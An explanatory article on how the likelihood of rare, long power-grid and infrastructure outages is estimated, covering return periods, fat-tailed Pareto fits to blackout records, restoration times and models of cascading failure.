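# Rare, long infrastructure outages: how their likelihood is estimated and compared with natural hazards

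## What do "fat tail" and "one-in-100-year outage" mean?

An infrastructure outage is the loss of an essential service such as electricity, water, telecommunications or computing. Most outages are short and local, such as when a branch falls on a power line and a crew restores power to the street within hours. A few affect millions of people or last for days, and these account for a large part of the total time people spend without service. In a long outage, many users lose an essential service for a day or more. A very long outage lasts a week or more.

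Engineers, statisticians and government planners try to estimate how often long infrastructure outages occur, because the answer affects how much a country should spend on preventing and preparing for them. They usually express the result as a return period ("a one-in-100-year outage") or as a statement about a distribution ("outage sizes have a fat tail"). Both phrases have exact meanings that people often misread. Most of the evidence on rare outages comes from power grids, because electricity has the best records of any infrastructure service.

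### Measuring an outage

Engineers measure the size of a power outage by the unserved demand, in megawatts (MW), or by the number of customers without supply. Each connection counts as one customer, so a family of five counts once. Engineers measure duration separately, and they calculate customer-minutes interrupted by multiplying the number of customers cut off by the minutes each was without service.

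Which of two outages ranks as larger can depend on whether they are measured by people affected or by duration. On 28 April 2025 the power systems of continental Spain and Portugal collapsed completely, in the most severe blackout on the European system in over 20 years, according to *28 April 2025 Blackout* by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators. Spain lost 25,638 MW and took 16 hours to restore power, while Portugal lost 5,900 MW and took 12 hours, the trade publication Digital Substation reported. The blackout affected around 60 million people, according to heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations*. In January 2026 an arson attack on a cable bridge in Berlin cut off about 45,000 households, with some 100,000 people, and over 2,200 businesses, according to OSW's *Consequences of the Berlin blackout* (2026). That outage lasted around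 100 hours, according to *Electricity is now restored for everyone* (2026) by the local grid operator, Stromnetz Berlin.

Only the Berlin failure was a long outage in the sense above, but the Iberian one was far larger in total. If people in Spain and Portugal were without power for just five hours on average, they lost 300 million person-hours of supply, compared with at most 10 million in Berlin.

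Utilities usually report customer-minutes as a yearly average per customer, the System Average Interruption Duration Index (SAIDI). In the United States it was 11 hours in 2024, according to the federal Energy Information Administration's *Hurricanes in 2024 led to the most hours without power* (2025). Major events, chiefly hurricanes, accounted for nearly nine of those hours, compared with an average of nearly four a year over the previous decade. Routine interruptions add about two hours in a typical year. Because major events make the index vary widely from year to year, utilities often calculate it without "major event days", when interruptions exceed a threshold derived from the previous five years. This makes the index steadier but excludes most of the long outages.

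Duration also has the poorest records. Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2016), in *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk*, studied 22 years of reports on large North American blackouts, such as those that cut off more than 50,000 customers for at least an hour. They analysed the megawatts lost and the number of customers affected, but not duration, because the duration entries were incomplete and hard to interpret. Their statistics therefore give only indirect evidence of how long blackouts last.

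### Risk

Engineers commonly define risk as probability times consequence. TU Delft's textbook chapter *Definition of Risk* expresses it as expected damage per year. For example, an outage with a 1% annual chance and a cost of €100 million carries a risk of €1 million a year. Engineers can use this definition to compare the total risk from small outages with the total risk from large ones.

Multiplying likelihood by consequence also loses information. A fault that occurs every year and costs €1 million carries the same risk by this measure as that 100-year outage, yet a utility can pay for the yearly fault out of its ordinary budget and might not survive the outage. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, called the product misleading for this reason. They preferred to define risk as a set of scenarios, each with its likelihood and consequence, and to show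 the whole range of damage as a curve. Most analysts now compare risks by the product but also consult the curve.

### Return periods

A return period is the average time between events of at least a given size. An event with a return period of T years has about a 1/T chance of occurring in any one year, so a 100-year event has about a 1% chance. The term is most familiar from floods. The US Geological Survey's guide *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row* explains that in the 1960s the United States government chose the 1% flood as the basis of its National Flood Insurance Program.

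A region that faces a 1% annual chance of an outage has a 99% chance of getting through one year without one. If the years are independent, its chance of getting through ten is 0.99^10, or 90.4%, which leaves a 9.6% chance of at least one outage. In general, the chance of at least one T-year event in n years is 1 − (1 − 1/T)^n. Ventura County Public Works' *Flood stats commonly asked questions* gives this formula for floods, and it works equally well for outages.

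| Return period | Within 1 year | Within 10 years | Within 30 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10% | 65% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 100 years | 1% | 9.6% | 26% | 63% |
| 1,000 years | 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 9.5% |

A 10-year event has about a one-in-three chance of not occurring in a given decade, and a 100-year event has a 37% chance of not occurring in a given century.

The intervals between rare events vary widely. Over 98 years on the Embarras River in Illinois, USGS found gaps of 4 to 28 years between floods above the 10-year level, with an average of about 10 years. Blackouts are similarly irregular. Carreras and colleagues estimated that the Western Interconnection, the grid that covers western North America, has a blackout of more than 10,000 MW every 11 years on average, but warned that the next gap has a better than even chance of being shorter than 8 years.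 When events arrive at random at a constant rate, short gaps are more common than long ones, and a few very long gaps raise the average. The median gap is then the average multiplied by the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.69). For these blackouts, that gives a median of 7.6 years, and about one gap in seven exceeds 22 years.

This calculation assumes that one blackout has no effect on the timing of the next. The records fit that assumption fairly well. Carreras and colleagues found timings consistent with random triggers, at a rate that drifts slowly over the years. So a blackout is about as likely soon after the last one as it is after a quiet decade. USGS now encourages people to say "1-percent flood" instead of "100-year flood", partly so that they don't expect such floods at regular intervals.

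### One place or any place

A return period means little without a specified area. Suppose a country has 50 regions, each with an independent 1% annual chance of a severe outage. The chance that no region has one in a given year is 0.99^50, or about 61%. At least one region would therefore have a "100-year outage" in about 39% of years, even if every regional estimate were correct.

Real regions are not independent, because they share storms, fuel supplies and transmission lines. Flood records give an idea of how much this matters. Troutman and Karlinger (2003), in *Regional flood probabilities*, estimated that at least one of 193 river sites around Puget Sound, in Washington State, has a 100-year flood once every 4.5 years on average, or a chance of about 22% a year. If the sites were independent, the chance would be about 86%. The 193 sites together behave like about 25 independent ones,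 because the same weather floods many of them at once. This correlation leaves the average number of sites flooded per year unchanged but concentrates the floods in fewer, worse years, when it is harder to borrow repair crews from a neighbour.

The 11-year figure for the Western Interconnection is also an "any place" figure. Carreras and colleagues estimate that the largest possible blackout there, a collapse of the entire grid, would be about 150,000 MW, so a 10,000 MW blackout would affect about one customer in fifteen. If every such blackout were exactly that size and affected customers at random, a given household would lose power this way about once every 165 years.

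### Exceedance curves and fat tails

A return period describes outages above one chosen size. An exceedance curve is a graph of how often, or with what probability, events exceed each size. To draw one from records, the analyst ranks the outages from largest to smallest and plots each outage's rank against its size. Dividing the ranks by the number of outages turns them into probabilities. Dividing them by the number of years on record gives annual frequencies, and 1 divided by an annual frequency is the return period for that size.

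Carreras and colleagues recommended using counts to explain such a curve to the public. At the rate in their Western data, there would be about 1,000 reported blackouts in 200 years. Of these, 441 would exceed 500 MW, 243 would exceed 1,000 MW, 45 would exceed 5,000 MW and 18 would exceed 10,000 MW.

The tail is the part of the curve that covers the largest events. A tail is fat if very large events become rarer slowly, roughly as a power of their size. (Many authors write "heavy tail" for the same thing.) The standard formula for a fat tail is the Pareto distribution:

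P(X > x) = (x / x_min)^(−α), for x ≥ x_min

Here X is the size of an outage, x_min is the size at which the tail begins, and α is the tail index. On logarithmic axes the curve becomes a straight line with slope −α, so a smaller α means a fatter tail. Doubling the size threshold halves the frequency of outages above it when α = 1 and quarters it when α = 2, whatever the starting threshold. Some authors instead quote the exponent of the probability density, which is α + 1, so exponents from different papers may not be directly comparable.

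An exponential tail falls much faster because each equal increase in size, rather than each doubling, divides the probability by the same factor. In the table, both tails start at the same point and fall by half when the size first doubles.

| Size, as a multiple of x_min | Chance of exceeding it: Pareto, α = 1 | Chance of exceeding it: exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
| 4 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 8 |
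| 8 | 1 in 8 | 1 in 128 |
| 16 | 1 in 16 | 1 in 32,768 |
| 32 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 2.1 billion |

The two columns are similar for small outages, which supply most of the data, but differ enormously for the large ones that planners worry about. An exponential curve drawn through the Western counts at 500 and 1,000 MW would predict about two blackouts above 5,000 MW in 200 years, while the data imply 45. It would predict a blackout above 10,000 MW roughly once in 38,000 years, while the data imply one every 11 years.

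### Averages that do not settle

A fat tail can also make the mean outage size infinite. Suppose that α = 1 and outages are sorted into size bands, each ending at twice the size where it starts. Every band holds half as many outages as the band below it, but those outages are twice as large, so every band adds the same amount to the mean. With no upper limit on size, there are infinitely many bands, so the mean is infinite. It is also infinite if α is less than 1, because each band then adds more than the one before. If α is greater than 1, each band adds less than the one before, and the mean is finite, at α/(α − 1) times x_min. That is 11 times x_min when α is 1.1 and twice x_min when α is 2.

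The variance measures how widely sizes scatter around the mean. Because it depends on the squares of the sizes, it needs a thinner tail than the mean does to be finite, and it is infinite whenever α is 2 or less. When α is between 1 and 2, the mean is finite, but the average of a sample approaches it very slowly because one huge event can outweigh all the others together. Infinite variance is common in practice. *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI* (Ahmad and Dobson, 2026) estimated α at 0.71 to 1.44 for the customer-minutes lost at five American utilities.

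Real outages have a maximum size, because a blackout cannot exceed the whole grid and crews eventually restore supply. Ahmad and Dobson took 43,830 minutes per customer as a rough ceiling, equivalent to every customer losing power for a month. Any such ceiling makes the mean and variance finite but does little to make them easier to estimate. For one utility in the northeastern United States, Ahmad and Dobson calculated that estimating the yearly total from larger events with a standard error of 10% would take about 160,000 of those events. The utility has about 134 a year, so the estimate would require some 1,200 years of records.

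The result also depends heavily on extreme outages that nobody has observed. When Carreras and colleagues added one hypothetical blackout of the entire Western grid to their 22 years of data, the estimated risk from large blackouts rose two- to fivefold.

### Chance variation and uncertainty of knowledge

A figure such as "once in 11 years" involves two kinds of uncertainty. The first is chance variation, which statisticians call aleatory uncertainty. Even if blackouts above 10,000 MW do occur once every 11 years on average, the next decade could bring none, one or three. If they occur at random, the chance of at least one in that decade is about 60%.

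The 11-year average may also be wrong, because it comes from only about two blackouts in a 22-year record. If the true average interval were 11 years, a record of that length would contain exactly two blackouts about 27% of the time. It would still contain exactly two about one time in eight if the true interval were 5 years or 30 years, so the data cannot rule out either. The chance of at least one such blackout in the next decade is about 86% if the interval is 5 years and about 28% if it is 30. Uncertainty about the true frequency, or about the model behind it, is called epistemic uncertainty.

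Longer records and better models reduce uncertainty of knowledge but not chance variation. They can also change an estimate while the hazard stays the same. USGS's *100 year flood* notes that hydrologists recalculate the level of a 100-year flood as new data arrive, and that a single huge flood can shift it. Kaplan and Garrick proposed "probability of frequency" to separate these two kinds of uncertainty. The analyst treats the frequency of an event as a fixed but unknown number and spreads probability over its possible values. This produces a family of exceedance curves instead of one. An analyst might, for instance, be 90% confident that outages of a given size occur no more often than the upper curve indicates, but only 50% confident of the same for the middle curve.

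## How fat are the tails in recorded outages?

Much of the evidence on large blackouts comes from one record, the reports of major disturbances that North American utilities must file. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) published these reports for 1984 to 2006. Utilities had to report an event if it cut off more than 50,000 customers for an hour or more, if it caused an uncontrolled loss of at least 300 MW for more than 15 minutes, or if operators deliberately disconnected at least 100 MW in an emergency. Hines, Apt and Talukdar (2009) calculated in *Large Blackouts in North America* that the record contains only about 4% of all customer interruptions in the United States, but probably most of the large ones.

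### Tail indices for North American blackouts

Carreras and colleagues fitted Pareto distributions to this record with a method that Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2009) set out in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*. The analyst first finds the size x_min above which the data lie closest to a power law, then estimates the tail index from the n events above that size:

α = n / Σ ln(x_i / x_min)

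To test the fit, a computer generates thousands of artificial data sets from the fitted power law. The p-value is the fraction of these sets that match a power law worse than the real data do. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if p is 0.1 or less.

| Grid and measure of size | Tail index α | Events in the tail | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| West, power lost | 0.98 ± 0.10 | 102 | 0.68 |
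| East, power lost | 0.82 ± 0.06 | 204 | 0.04 |
| All North America, power lost | 1.16 ± 0.10 | 123 | 0.45 |
| West, customers | 0.92 ± 0.11 | 70 | 0.99 |
| East, customers | 0.84 ± 0.07 | 153 | 0.37 |
| All North America, customers | 0.82 ± 0.05 | 252 | 0.59 |

All six estimates are close to 1, which indicates a very fat tail.

The Eastern data on power lost fit a power law badly. A likely reason is that they do not follow one all the way down to 245 MW, where the fitted Eastern tail begins. Carreras and colleagues attributed the poor fit to a shortage of large blackouts. This is unconvincing because scarce data usually make a power law harder to reject, as Clauset and colleagues point out, and the Eastern tail contains twice as many events as the Western one.

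Hines and colleagues found signs of such a bend in the same record. They merged duplicate reports, filled in missing sizes and scaled every blackout to the electricity demand of 2000. Their α rose from 0.90 when they started the tail at 300 MW to 0.97 at 500 MW and about 1.2 at 1,000 MW, whereas a true power law has the same α at every threshold. Different thresholds also explain most of the disagreement over α for customers affected. The estimates in the table start at 80,000 to 110,000 customers and give an α of 0.8 to 0.9. Hines and colleagues started at 291,000 and found 1.14, while Clauset and colleagues started at 230,000 and found 1.3 ± 0.3.

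For the largest North American blackouts, any α from about 0.8 to 1.3 is defensible. A tenfold increase in size makes a blackout about 6 times rarer if α is 0.8 and about 20 times rarer if α is 1.3.

The standard errors don't account for mistakes in the record. NERC's database recorded zero loss for the largest Western blackout, on 10 August 1996. Carreras and colleagues corrected it to 30,390 MW from an expert account, but Hines and colleagues list the same event at 12,500 MW. Only two Western blackouts in the record exceeded 10,000 MW, so a discrepancy this large matters at the large-blackout end of the curve.

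### Do blackouts arrive at random?

A return period is easiest to interpret if events arrive at random and at a constant rate. In *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions*, Weron and Simonsen (2006) argued that North American blackouts do not arrive this way. Among 646 blackouts from 1984 to 2002, they found more long gaps between blackouts than a constant rate would produce, and about 30% of the blackouts fell in July and August. They saw this as evidence against self-organized criticality, a theory in which a grid's growth and upgrades keep it near the point where a disturbance can spread to any size. They thought such a grid should produce exponentially distributed gaps.

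Carreras and colleagues replied in 2016 that the triggers could still be random if their rate drifted over the years. If the daily rate is spread evenly between β₀ and β₁, the chance of a gap longer than t days is:

P(gap > t) = (e^(−β₀t) − e^(−β₁t)) / ((β₁ − β₀)t)

For the Eastern grid, they estimated rates of 0.016 to 0.13 blackouts a day. The formula gives a 1.8% chance that a gap between blackouts exceeds 100 days, compared with 0.07% at a constant rate midway between those two. They added that the gaps don't test the theory, because they depend on the storms and faults that start blackouts, while the theory concerns how far blackouts spread.

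This reply fits the data, but it means that the rate is not constant. Hines and colleagues confirmed that blackouts peak in late summer and midwinter, mostly because of storms, and found them 3.9 times as frequent between 3 and 7 p.m. as between 11 p.m. and 2 a.m. Some of the apparent irregularity comes from poor reporting. The longest gap that Weron and Simonsen found in the data to 1998, 252 days, probably reflects missing records, since the database has no entries from March to November 1998.

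### Large blackouts against medium ones

With a tail this fat, rare large blackouts can do more total harm than common smaller ones. Carreras and colleagues estimated how much more for the Western grid. They classed blackouts of 100 to 1,000 MW as medium and those above 1,000 MW as large, then multiplied the frequency of each blackout size by its cost and added up the results for each group.

Whether large blackouts carry more risk than medium ones depends on how fast cost rises with size. One estimate assumes that direct cost is proportional to the energy customers go without, which is power multiplied by duration, and that duration grows as the square root of the power lost. Cost then grows as power to the 1.5, and large blackouts carry about 12 times as much risk as medium ones (700 versus 60, in arbitrary units).

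| Cost grows as | Largest blackout included | Medium | Large | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power^1.5 | 30,390 MW (observed) | 60 | 700 | 12 |
| Power | 30,390 MW (observed) | 3 | 8 | 2.7 |
| Power^1.5 | 150,000 MW (hypothetical) | 60 | 3,300 | 55 |
| Power | 150,000 MW (hypothetical) | 3 | 16 | 5.3 |

When α is 1 and an outage's cost is proportional to the power lost, each tenfold range of outage sizes carries the same risk. If cost grows as the power lost, raised to the exponent 1.5, each tenfold range carries about three times the risk of the range below it.

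The main uncertainty is whether larger blackouts last longer. Hines and colleagues found no correlation between size and duration (−0.02) in 223 blackouts of at least 300 MW. Carreras and colleagues filled gaps in the duration data from public sources and found that the duration of larger blackouts grew roughly as power to the 0.69. They used the square root as a deliberately low estimate. If size and duration are unrelated, the second row of the table is the better guide, and large blackouts carry nearly three times the risk of medium ones rather than twelve times. Large blackouts carry more risk than medium ones under every assumption in the table, but "more than ten times" depends on weak duration data.

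### Customer-minutes at five utilities

NERC's record leaves out the smaller failures of local distribution networks, the lower-voltage lines that carry power to homes and businesses. Utilities log these failures in far more detail, usually with the start, end and number of customers for every outage. Ahmad and Dobson analysed such logs from five American utilities. They treated outages that overlapped in time as a single event, such as all the faults from one storm, and calculated the customer-minutes interrupted in each event. To compare utilities, they divided each total by the number of customers the utility served.

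| Area | Customers served | Years of data | Tail index α | Largest event (minutes per customer served) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northeastern US, unnamed utility | 308,000 | 6 | 0.83 | 820 |
| Muscatine, Iowa | 11,600 | 17 | 0.74 | 288 |
| North central Massachusetts | 30,700 | 11 | 0.71 | 654 |
| Western Massachusetts | 193,000 | 10 | 1.07 | 345 |
| Suffolk County area, Massachusetts | 484,000 | 11 | 1.44 | 16 |

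Each estimate uses roughly 440 to 1,280 events, so the standard errors are about 0.02 to 0.07 if the tails follow a power law. Chance alone cannot explain the differences between utilities. The Suffolk County area, which includes Boston and is the only heavily urban area of the five, has the thinnest tail.

These tails start at very small events, so there are many events to fit. In Muscatine the tail begins at about 240 customer-minutes, or one household losing power for four hours. In the Suffolk County area it begins at about 147,000 customer-minutes, or some 600 households losing power for four hours. The estimates of α therefore mostly describe routine faults and ordinary storms. They show that the curve is nearly straight over a wide range of sizes but provide little direct information about disasters.

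The tail also varies with the cause. Ahmad and Dobson (2026) counted the line outages in each event at a northeastern utility in *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages*. They found an α of 1.3 overall, 1.03 for events mainly involving trees and 2.5 for causes other than trees and weather. For events the utility attributed mainly to weather, α was 0.50, but that figure comes from only 29 events.

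### How long restoration takes

Duration is harder to study than size because crews restore customers in stages. A report with one end time often gives the moment when the last customers regained power, long after most of the others. Hines and colleagues found usable start and restoration times for only about 70% of the events in NERC's record. A newer data set, EAGLE-I, covers almost every US county, but it only counts the customers without power in each county every 15 minutes, according to *Extracting resilience events from utility outage data based on overlapping times* (2025). These counts cannot show how long any particular household was without power.

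Individual faults have a clear end, and their durations are highly skewed. *Quantifying the resilience benefits of undergrounding a circuit with utility data* (2026) reports that outages on overhead distribution lines most often lasted about 82 minutes. About 93% ended within 400 minutes, but the mean was 336 minutes and the longest lasted nearly 11 days.

*Typical models of the distribution system restoration process* (Ahmad and Dobson, 2026) measured the time from the first restoration to the last in whole events at four utilities. Above a threshold of roughly five to seven hours, the tail exponent α ranged from 1.58 to 1.90. In all three Massachusetts areas, restoration time had a thinner tail than customer-minutes. In north central Massachusetts, for example, α was 1.58 for time and 0.71 for customer-minutes. This makes sense because customer-minutes combine time with the number of people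 affected, and events with more faults also took longer to repair. Median restoration time rose more than proportionally with the number of faults.

European records suggest a much fatter tail. Rosas-Casals and Solé (2009), in *Analysis of major failures in Europe's power grid*, studied 908 major events on the continental transmission grid from 2002 to 2008. They found an α of 0.69 ± 0.07 for restoration times above 150 minutes (they quote the density exponent, 1.69). A power law with a cut-off fitted somewhat better than a pure one, so the tail may thin out at long durations. The longest restoration in the data is 44,640 minutes (exactly 31 days). The grid operators' association published the data month by month, so this may be a reporting limit rather than a real repair time.

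Transmission lines in the US Pacific Northwest have a similar α. *Revisiting power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (Hartmann, Deng and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier study that found an α of 0.84 in 14 years of restoration times at the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal transmission operator. The paper's own analysis of Bonneville's line outages gave 0.85, and its analysis of unplanned power plant outages in Europe and California gave 0.83 to 1.15. These figures describe how long equipment was out of service. A slow repair need not mean a long blackout, because high-voltage networks have alternative routes and the loss of one line usually cuts off nobody.

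Other researchers have modeled transmission repair times with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the repair time follows a bell curve. *Using historical utility outage data to compute overall transmission grid resilience* (2019) gives a standard deviation of 2.43 for that logarithm. At that value, about one repair in six takes more than 11 times the median, and about one in 44 takes more than 129 times the median. *How long is a resilience event in a transmission system?* (2022) found that a lognormal also fitted restoration times within single events reasonably well, including some extremely late final repairs.

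Hines and colleagues rejected a power law for the duration of North American blackouts of at least 300 MW (p = 0.001). A Weibull distribution, whose tail falls faster than any power law, fitted well (p = 0.83). Only 24 of the blackouts in their data lasted more than 100 hours, and the frequency dropped steeply beyond that duration.

These results have very different implications for long outages. If α is 1.6, about 11% of restorations that last more than six hours also last more than a day, and 0.5% last more than a week. If α is 0.69, the shares are 38% and 10%. The utility figures are probably the better guide to what customers experience, since they come from detailed logs of faults on the networks that serve customers. But they cover only four utilities for 6 to 11 years, and very few of their events lasted a week.

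### Power law, lognormal or cut-off?

Researchers agree that large outages are much more common than an exponential curve fitted to small ones would suggest, but they disagree about the shape of the tail. Hines and colleagues claimed strong statistical support for a power law in blackout sizes. When they looked only at blackouts above about 1,000 MW, however, a Weibull curve also passed their test, with a p-value of 0.19 against 0.76 for the power law. Clauset and colleagues called the support for a power law "moderate". Their blackout data fitted one well (p = 0.62), but in direct comparisons they could not distinguish it from a lognormal, a power law with a cut-off or even an exponential.

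Clauset and colleagues drew artificial samples from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential, and found that their test could not tell them apart with 100 observations or fewer. The tail of their blackout data contained 59 events. With so few events, a straight line on logarithmic axes is weak evidence of a power law, because other distributions can also look straight over the range of the data.

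Rosas-Casals and Solé criticised most earlier blackout studies for poor statistical analysis. In some cases, they wrote, looking at the data was enough to dismiss the claimed power law. In their European data, the power law covered only 10% to 17% of events, depending on the measure. They wrote that they could rule out a lognormal, but their p-values for that comparison were 0.68 to 0.75, so the test was inconclusive. *Modelling major failures in power grids in the whole range* (Prieto, Sarabia and Sáez, 2013) sought one formula for both small and large European failures. The Pareto II distribution, which curves at small sizes and approaches a power law at large ones, fit restoration time best of the six tested. It also described energy not supplied and power lost adequately.

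Even with hundreds of events per utility, Ahmad and Dobson found no significant preference between a power law and a lognormal. When each was tested separately, the power law passed at three of the five utilities and the lognormal at four. A lognormal curve bends steadily downwards on logarithmic axes, but at four utilities the best-fitting lognormal was so wide that the bend was barely visible.

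The choice of distribution matters little within the range of the data but a great deal beyond it. Suppose an analyst fits three distributions to the Western blackout rates: a Pareto, a Pareto that ends at 150,000 MW (the whole Western grid), and a lognormal. Each is fitted to give 243 blackouts above 1,000 MW and 18 above 10,000 MW in 200 years.

| Curve | Blackouts above 5,000 MW in 200 years | Return period above 100,000 MW |
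|---|---|---|
| Pareto | 39 | 150 years |
| Pareto ending at 150,000 MW | 40 | 375 years |
| Lognormal | 47 | 850 years |

The record implies 45 blackouts above 5,000 MW, which is compatible with all three, but the three give return periods for a collapse of two-thirds of the grid that differ almost sixfold.

Physical limits rule out an endless power law, but they do not show where the curve starts to bend. Carreras and colleagues note that no blackout in the record came close to shutting down a whole interconnection. Some cascade models predict that blackouts become rare quickly near that limit, while others allow a higher chance of total collapse. In *Quantifying distribution system resilience from utility data*, Ahmad and Dobson (2024) found an α of 0.79 for the cost of outages to customers in one utility's area, and warned that it is uncertain how far the power law extends past the largest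 observed event. In later work they extend it anyway, up to an assumed maximum. They consider it unlikely that the worst possible blackout has already happened, and the power law is the more cautious choice because it predicts more extreme events than a lognormal does.

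## Why do some failures spread so far or last so long?

Outage records cannot establish the likelihood of outages more extreme than any yet recorded, so researchers also study the mechanisms behind large outages. Spread and duration have mostly separate causes. A blackout spreads when the failure of one component overloads or disconnects others, often within minutes. Its duration depends on how quickly operators can restart the grid and crews can repair or replace damaged equipment.

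### How a cascade spreads

Most large blackouts that start on high-voltage grids are cascades, in which one component's failure causes others to fail. A cascade typically begins with an event such as a tree touching a line. Protection equipment disconnects the line to prevent damage, and its power shifts at once to other lines. If this overloads another line, protection equipment disconnects that one too, and the remaining lines must carry still more. The cascade ends when the remaining lines can carry the load. Sometimes so many lines are lost before then that the grid splits into separate islands, and an island with too little generation must disconnect customers or collapse.

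Losing a line changes power flows across the whole network, so the next component to fail may be far from the last one. Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2007), in *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts*, add that these interactions are stronger on a heavily loaded grid, where each component can take on less extra power. Engineers design grids to withstand the most likely failures and combinations of failures, so the cascades that grow large often involve combinations nobody anticipated.

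The blackout of 8 September 2011 in southern California and Arizona followed this pattern. *A Proposal for Infrastructure Adaptation and Cascading Failures for Black Swans* (Hoff, 2023) describes how one major transmission line in Arizona failed during peak demand in San Diego. San Diego's supply shifted to lower-voltage equipment, which overloaded and failed. The blackout then caused road gridlock and sewage spills and stopped some water services.

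### The branching model

The simplest model of a cascade treats failures like a family tree. Each failure directly causes λ further failures on average, each of those causes λ more, and so on. If λ is less than 1, one initial failure leads to an average total of:

1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … = 1 / (1 − λ)

The average total is 2 when λ is 0.5 and 10 when λ is 0.9, and the chance of a very large cascade rises far more steeply. For the number of failures that each failure directly causes, the last column of the table uses a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of random events.

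| λ | Average total failures | Chance of at least 100 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 in 60 billion |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 in 60 |
| 1 | infinite | 1 in 13 |

For λ near or below 1, the chance of exactly r failures is roughly proportional to:

r^(−1.5) × e^(−r/r₀), where r₀ = 1 / (λ − 1 − ln λ)

Cascades much smaller than r₀ follow a power law with a tail index α of 0.5, and the probability of larger ones falls exponentially with size. r₀ is about 5 failures when λ is 0.5 and about 190 when it is 0.9. At λ = 1, the critical point, the power law continues until the number of components limits the cascade's size. Above 1, a cascade may still die out early, but otherwise it grows until something outside the model stops it.

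*Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data* (Dobson, Carrington and colleagues, 2017) estimated λ from 10,942 automatic line outages over 14 years at a North American utility. It grouped outages less than an hour apart into a cascade, and outages within a minute of each other into a generation. λ was 0.28, and 84% of the cascades ended with the first generation. Most of these short cascades cut off no customers.

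λ was much higher in cascades with a weather-related cause (0.55) than in those without one (0.13). However, the method counts any outage within an hour of the previous one as part of the cascade, even if the wind just blew down another line. The weather figure therefore includes separate damage from the same storm as well as true spread.

A constant λ also understates the chance that a cascade will continue once it is under way. *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric* (Dobson, 2018) reports, from the same data, that each new generation made another one more likely. The fitted distribution implies a 17% chance that the first generation leads to a second, a 38% chance that the second leads to a third, and about an 80% chance that the ninth leads to a tenth. About one cascade in 200 reached ten generations. If the chance had stayed at 17%, only about one in nine million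 would have.

### Do grids drift towards a critical point?

The branching model produces a long power law only when λ is close to 1, so explaining fat tails also requires explaining why grids would operate near that point.

Heavy loading is an obvious possible reason that some failures spread so far. Dobson and colleagues (2007) modeled 1,000 identical components with random loads, in which each failure adds a small fixed load to all the other components. The spread depends on λ, the average number of further failures that each failure causes early in the cascade. When the average load is 60% of capacity, λ is 0.5 and the distribution of cascade sizes has a roughly exponential tail. At 80%, λ reaches 1 and the distribution follows a power law. At 90%, λ is 2 and a small disturbance has an 80% chance of bringing down all 1,000 components.

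They argued that real grids settle near the critical point through self-organized criticality. Growing demand, which they put at about 2% a year, uses up spare capacity, while blackouts prompt engineers to strengthen the lines involved. When a grid has plenty of spare capacity, blackouts and upgrades are rare, so growth erodes the margin until blackouts become frequent and the resulting upgrades restore some of it. In a computer simulation with both processes, average line loading settled at about 70% of capacity and blackout sizes resembled those in the North American record.

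If this theory is right, some safety measures could backfire. One simulated policy prevented overloaded lines from failing as long as fewer than ten were overloaded. Small events became rarer, but large ones became more common once the grid adjusted. Dobson and colleagues compared this to putting out every small forest fire, which lets brush build up until a much larger fire is possible. They left open how close real grids are to this equilibrium.

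### Or do blackouts inherit the sizes of cities?

Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart proposed a simpler explanation in *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020). When a cascade splits a grid into islands, at least one island has too little power, and the shortage grows with the island's population. City sizes have a fat tail, so the population of a very large island comes mostly from its biggest city. Blackout sizes should therefore have the same tail index as city sizes.

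In the model, the power lost is a fixed share of the largest city's demand. This share is the grid's loading level multiplied by the fraction of the network that the cascade cuts off from the city. If the grid runs at 90% of its emergency limits and the cascade cuts the city off from a third of the network, the city loses 30% of its supply. The details of the cascade affect how often large blackouts occur, but α depends only on the cities.

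The American data fit this prediction well. Nesti and colleagues estimated α at 1.31 ± 0.08 for blackouts that affected more than about 140,000 customers between 2002 and 2018, and at 1.37 ± 0.08 for cities with more than about 52,000 people. When they drew the simulated cities' sizes from a uniform distribution, the fat tail in blackout sizes disappeared.

*Heavy tails in dynamic flow networks* (Janicka, Sloothaak and colleagues, 2026) extended the argument to road traffic and other networks. It showed that the index becomes α/δ if the cost of a disruption grows as demand to the power δ. With δ = 1, the index for costs is the same as the cities' index, 1.37. With δ = 1.5, it would be 0.91, so costs would have a much fatter tail than the number of customers affected.

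### Testing the two explanations

Estimates of the tail index (α) fit the city-size explanation better than the branching model, though not decisively. A branching process at its critical point gives an α of 0.5, while most North American estimates lie between about 0.8 and 1.3. But the branching model counts failed components, and a blackout's effect on customers need not grow in proportion to that count. The city-size explanation applies only to the largest blackouts, so it is best tested against the estimates with the highest thresholds. For customers affected, these are 1.14 to 1.31, reasonably close to the city-size value of 1.37.

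However, similar exponents are weak evidence of a shared cause. Nesti and colleagues used federal disturbance reports, which include hurricanes and other storms, and did not describe any step to separate these from cascades. A storm that breaks local power lines in a big city cuts off more people than the same storm in a small town, so city sizes could shape the tail even if no cascade took place.

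The theory has more trouble explaining small grids. Real cities have fixed sizes, so the only randomness left is where the first failure occurs. Nesti and colleagues found that a network then needs roughly 10,000 nodes to reproduce the power law. Their model of the German grid, with fewer than 600 nodes, did not produce one, even though *Why are blackouts in power grids heavy-tailed?* (Zwart, 2020) gives an index of 1.28 for German cities. Yet the studies that Dobson and colleagues collected in 2007 report approximate power laws in Norway, Sweden and New Zealand, with α between 0.6 and 0.7. These estimates are older and partly based on energy instead of customers, but the city-size model does not readily explain them.

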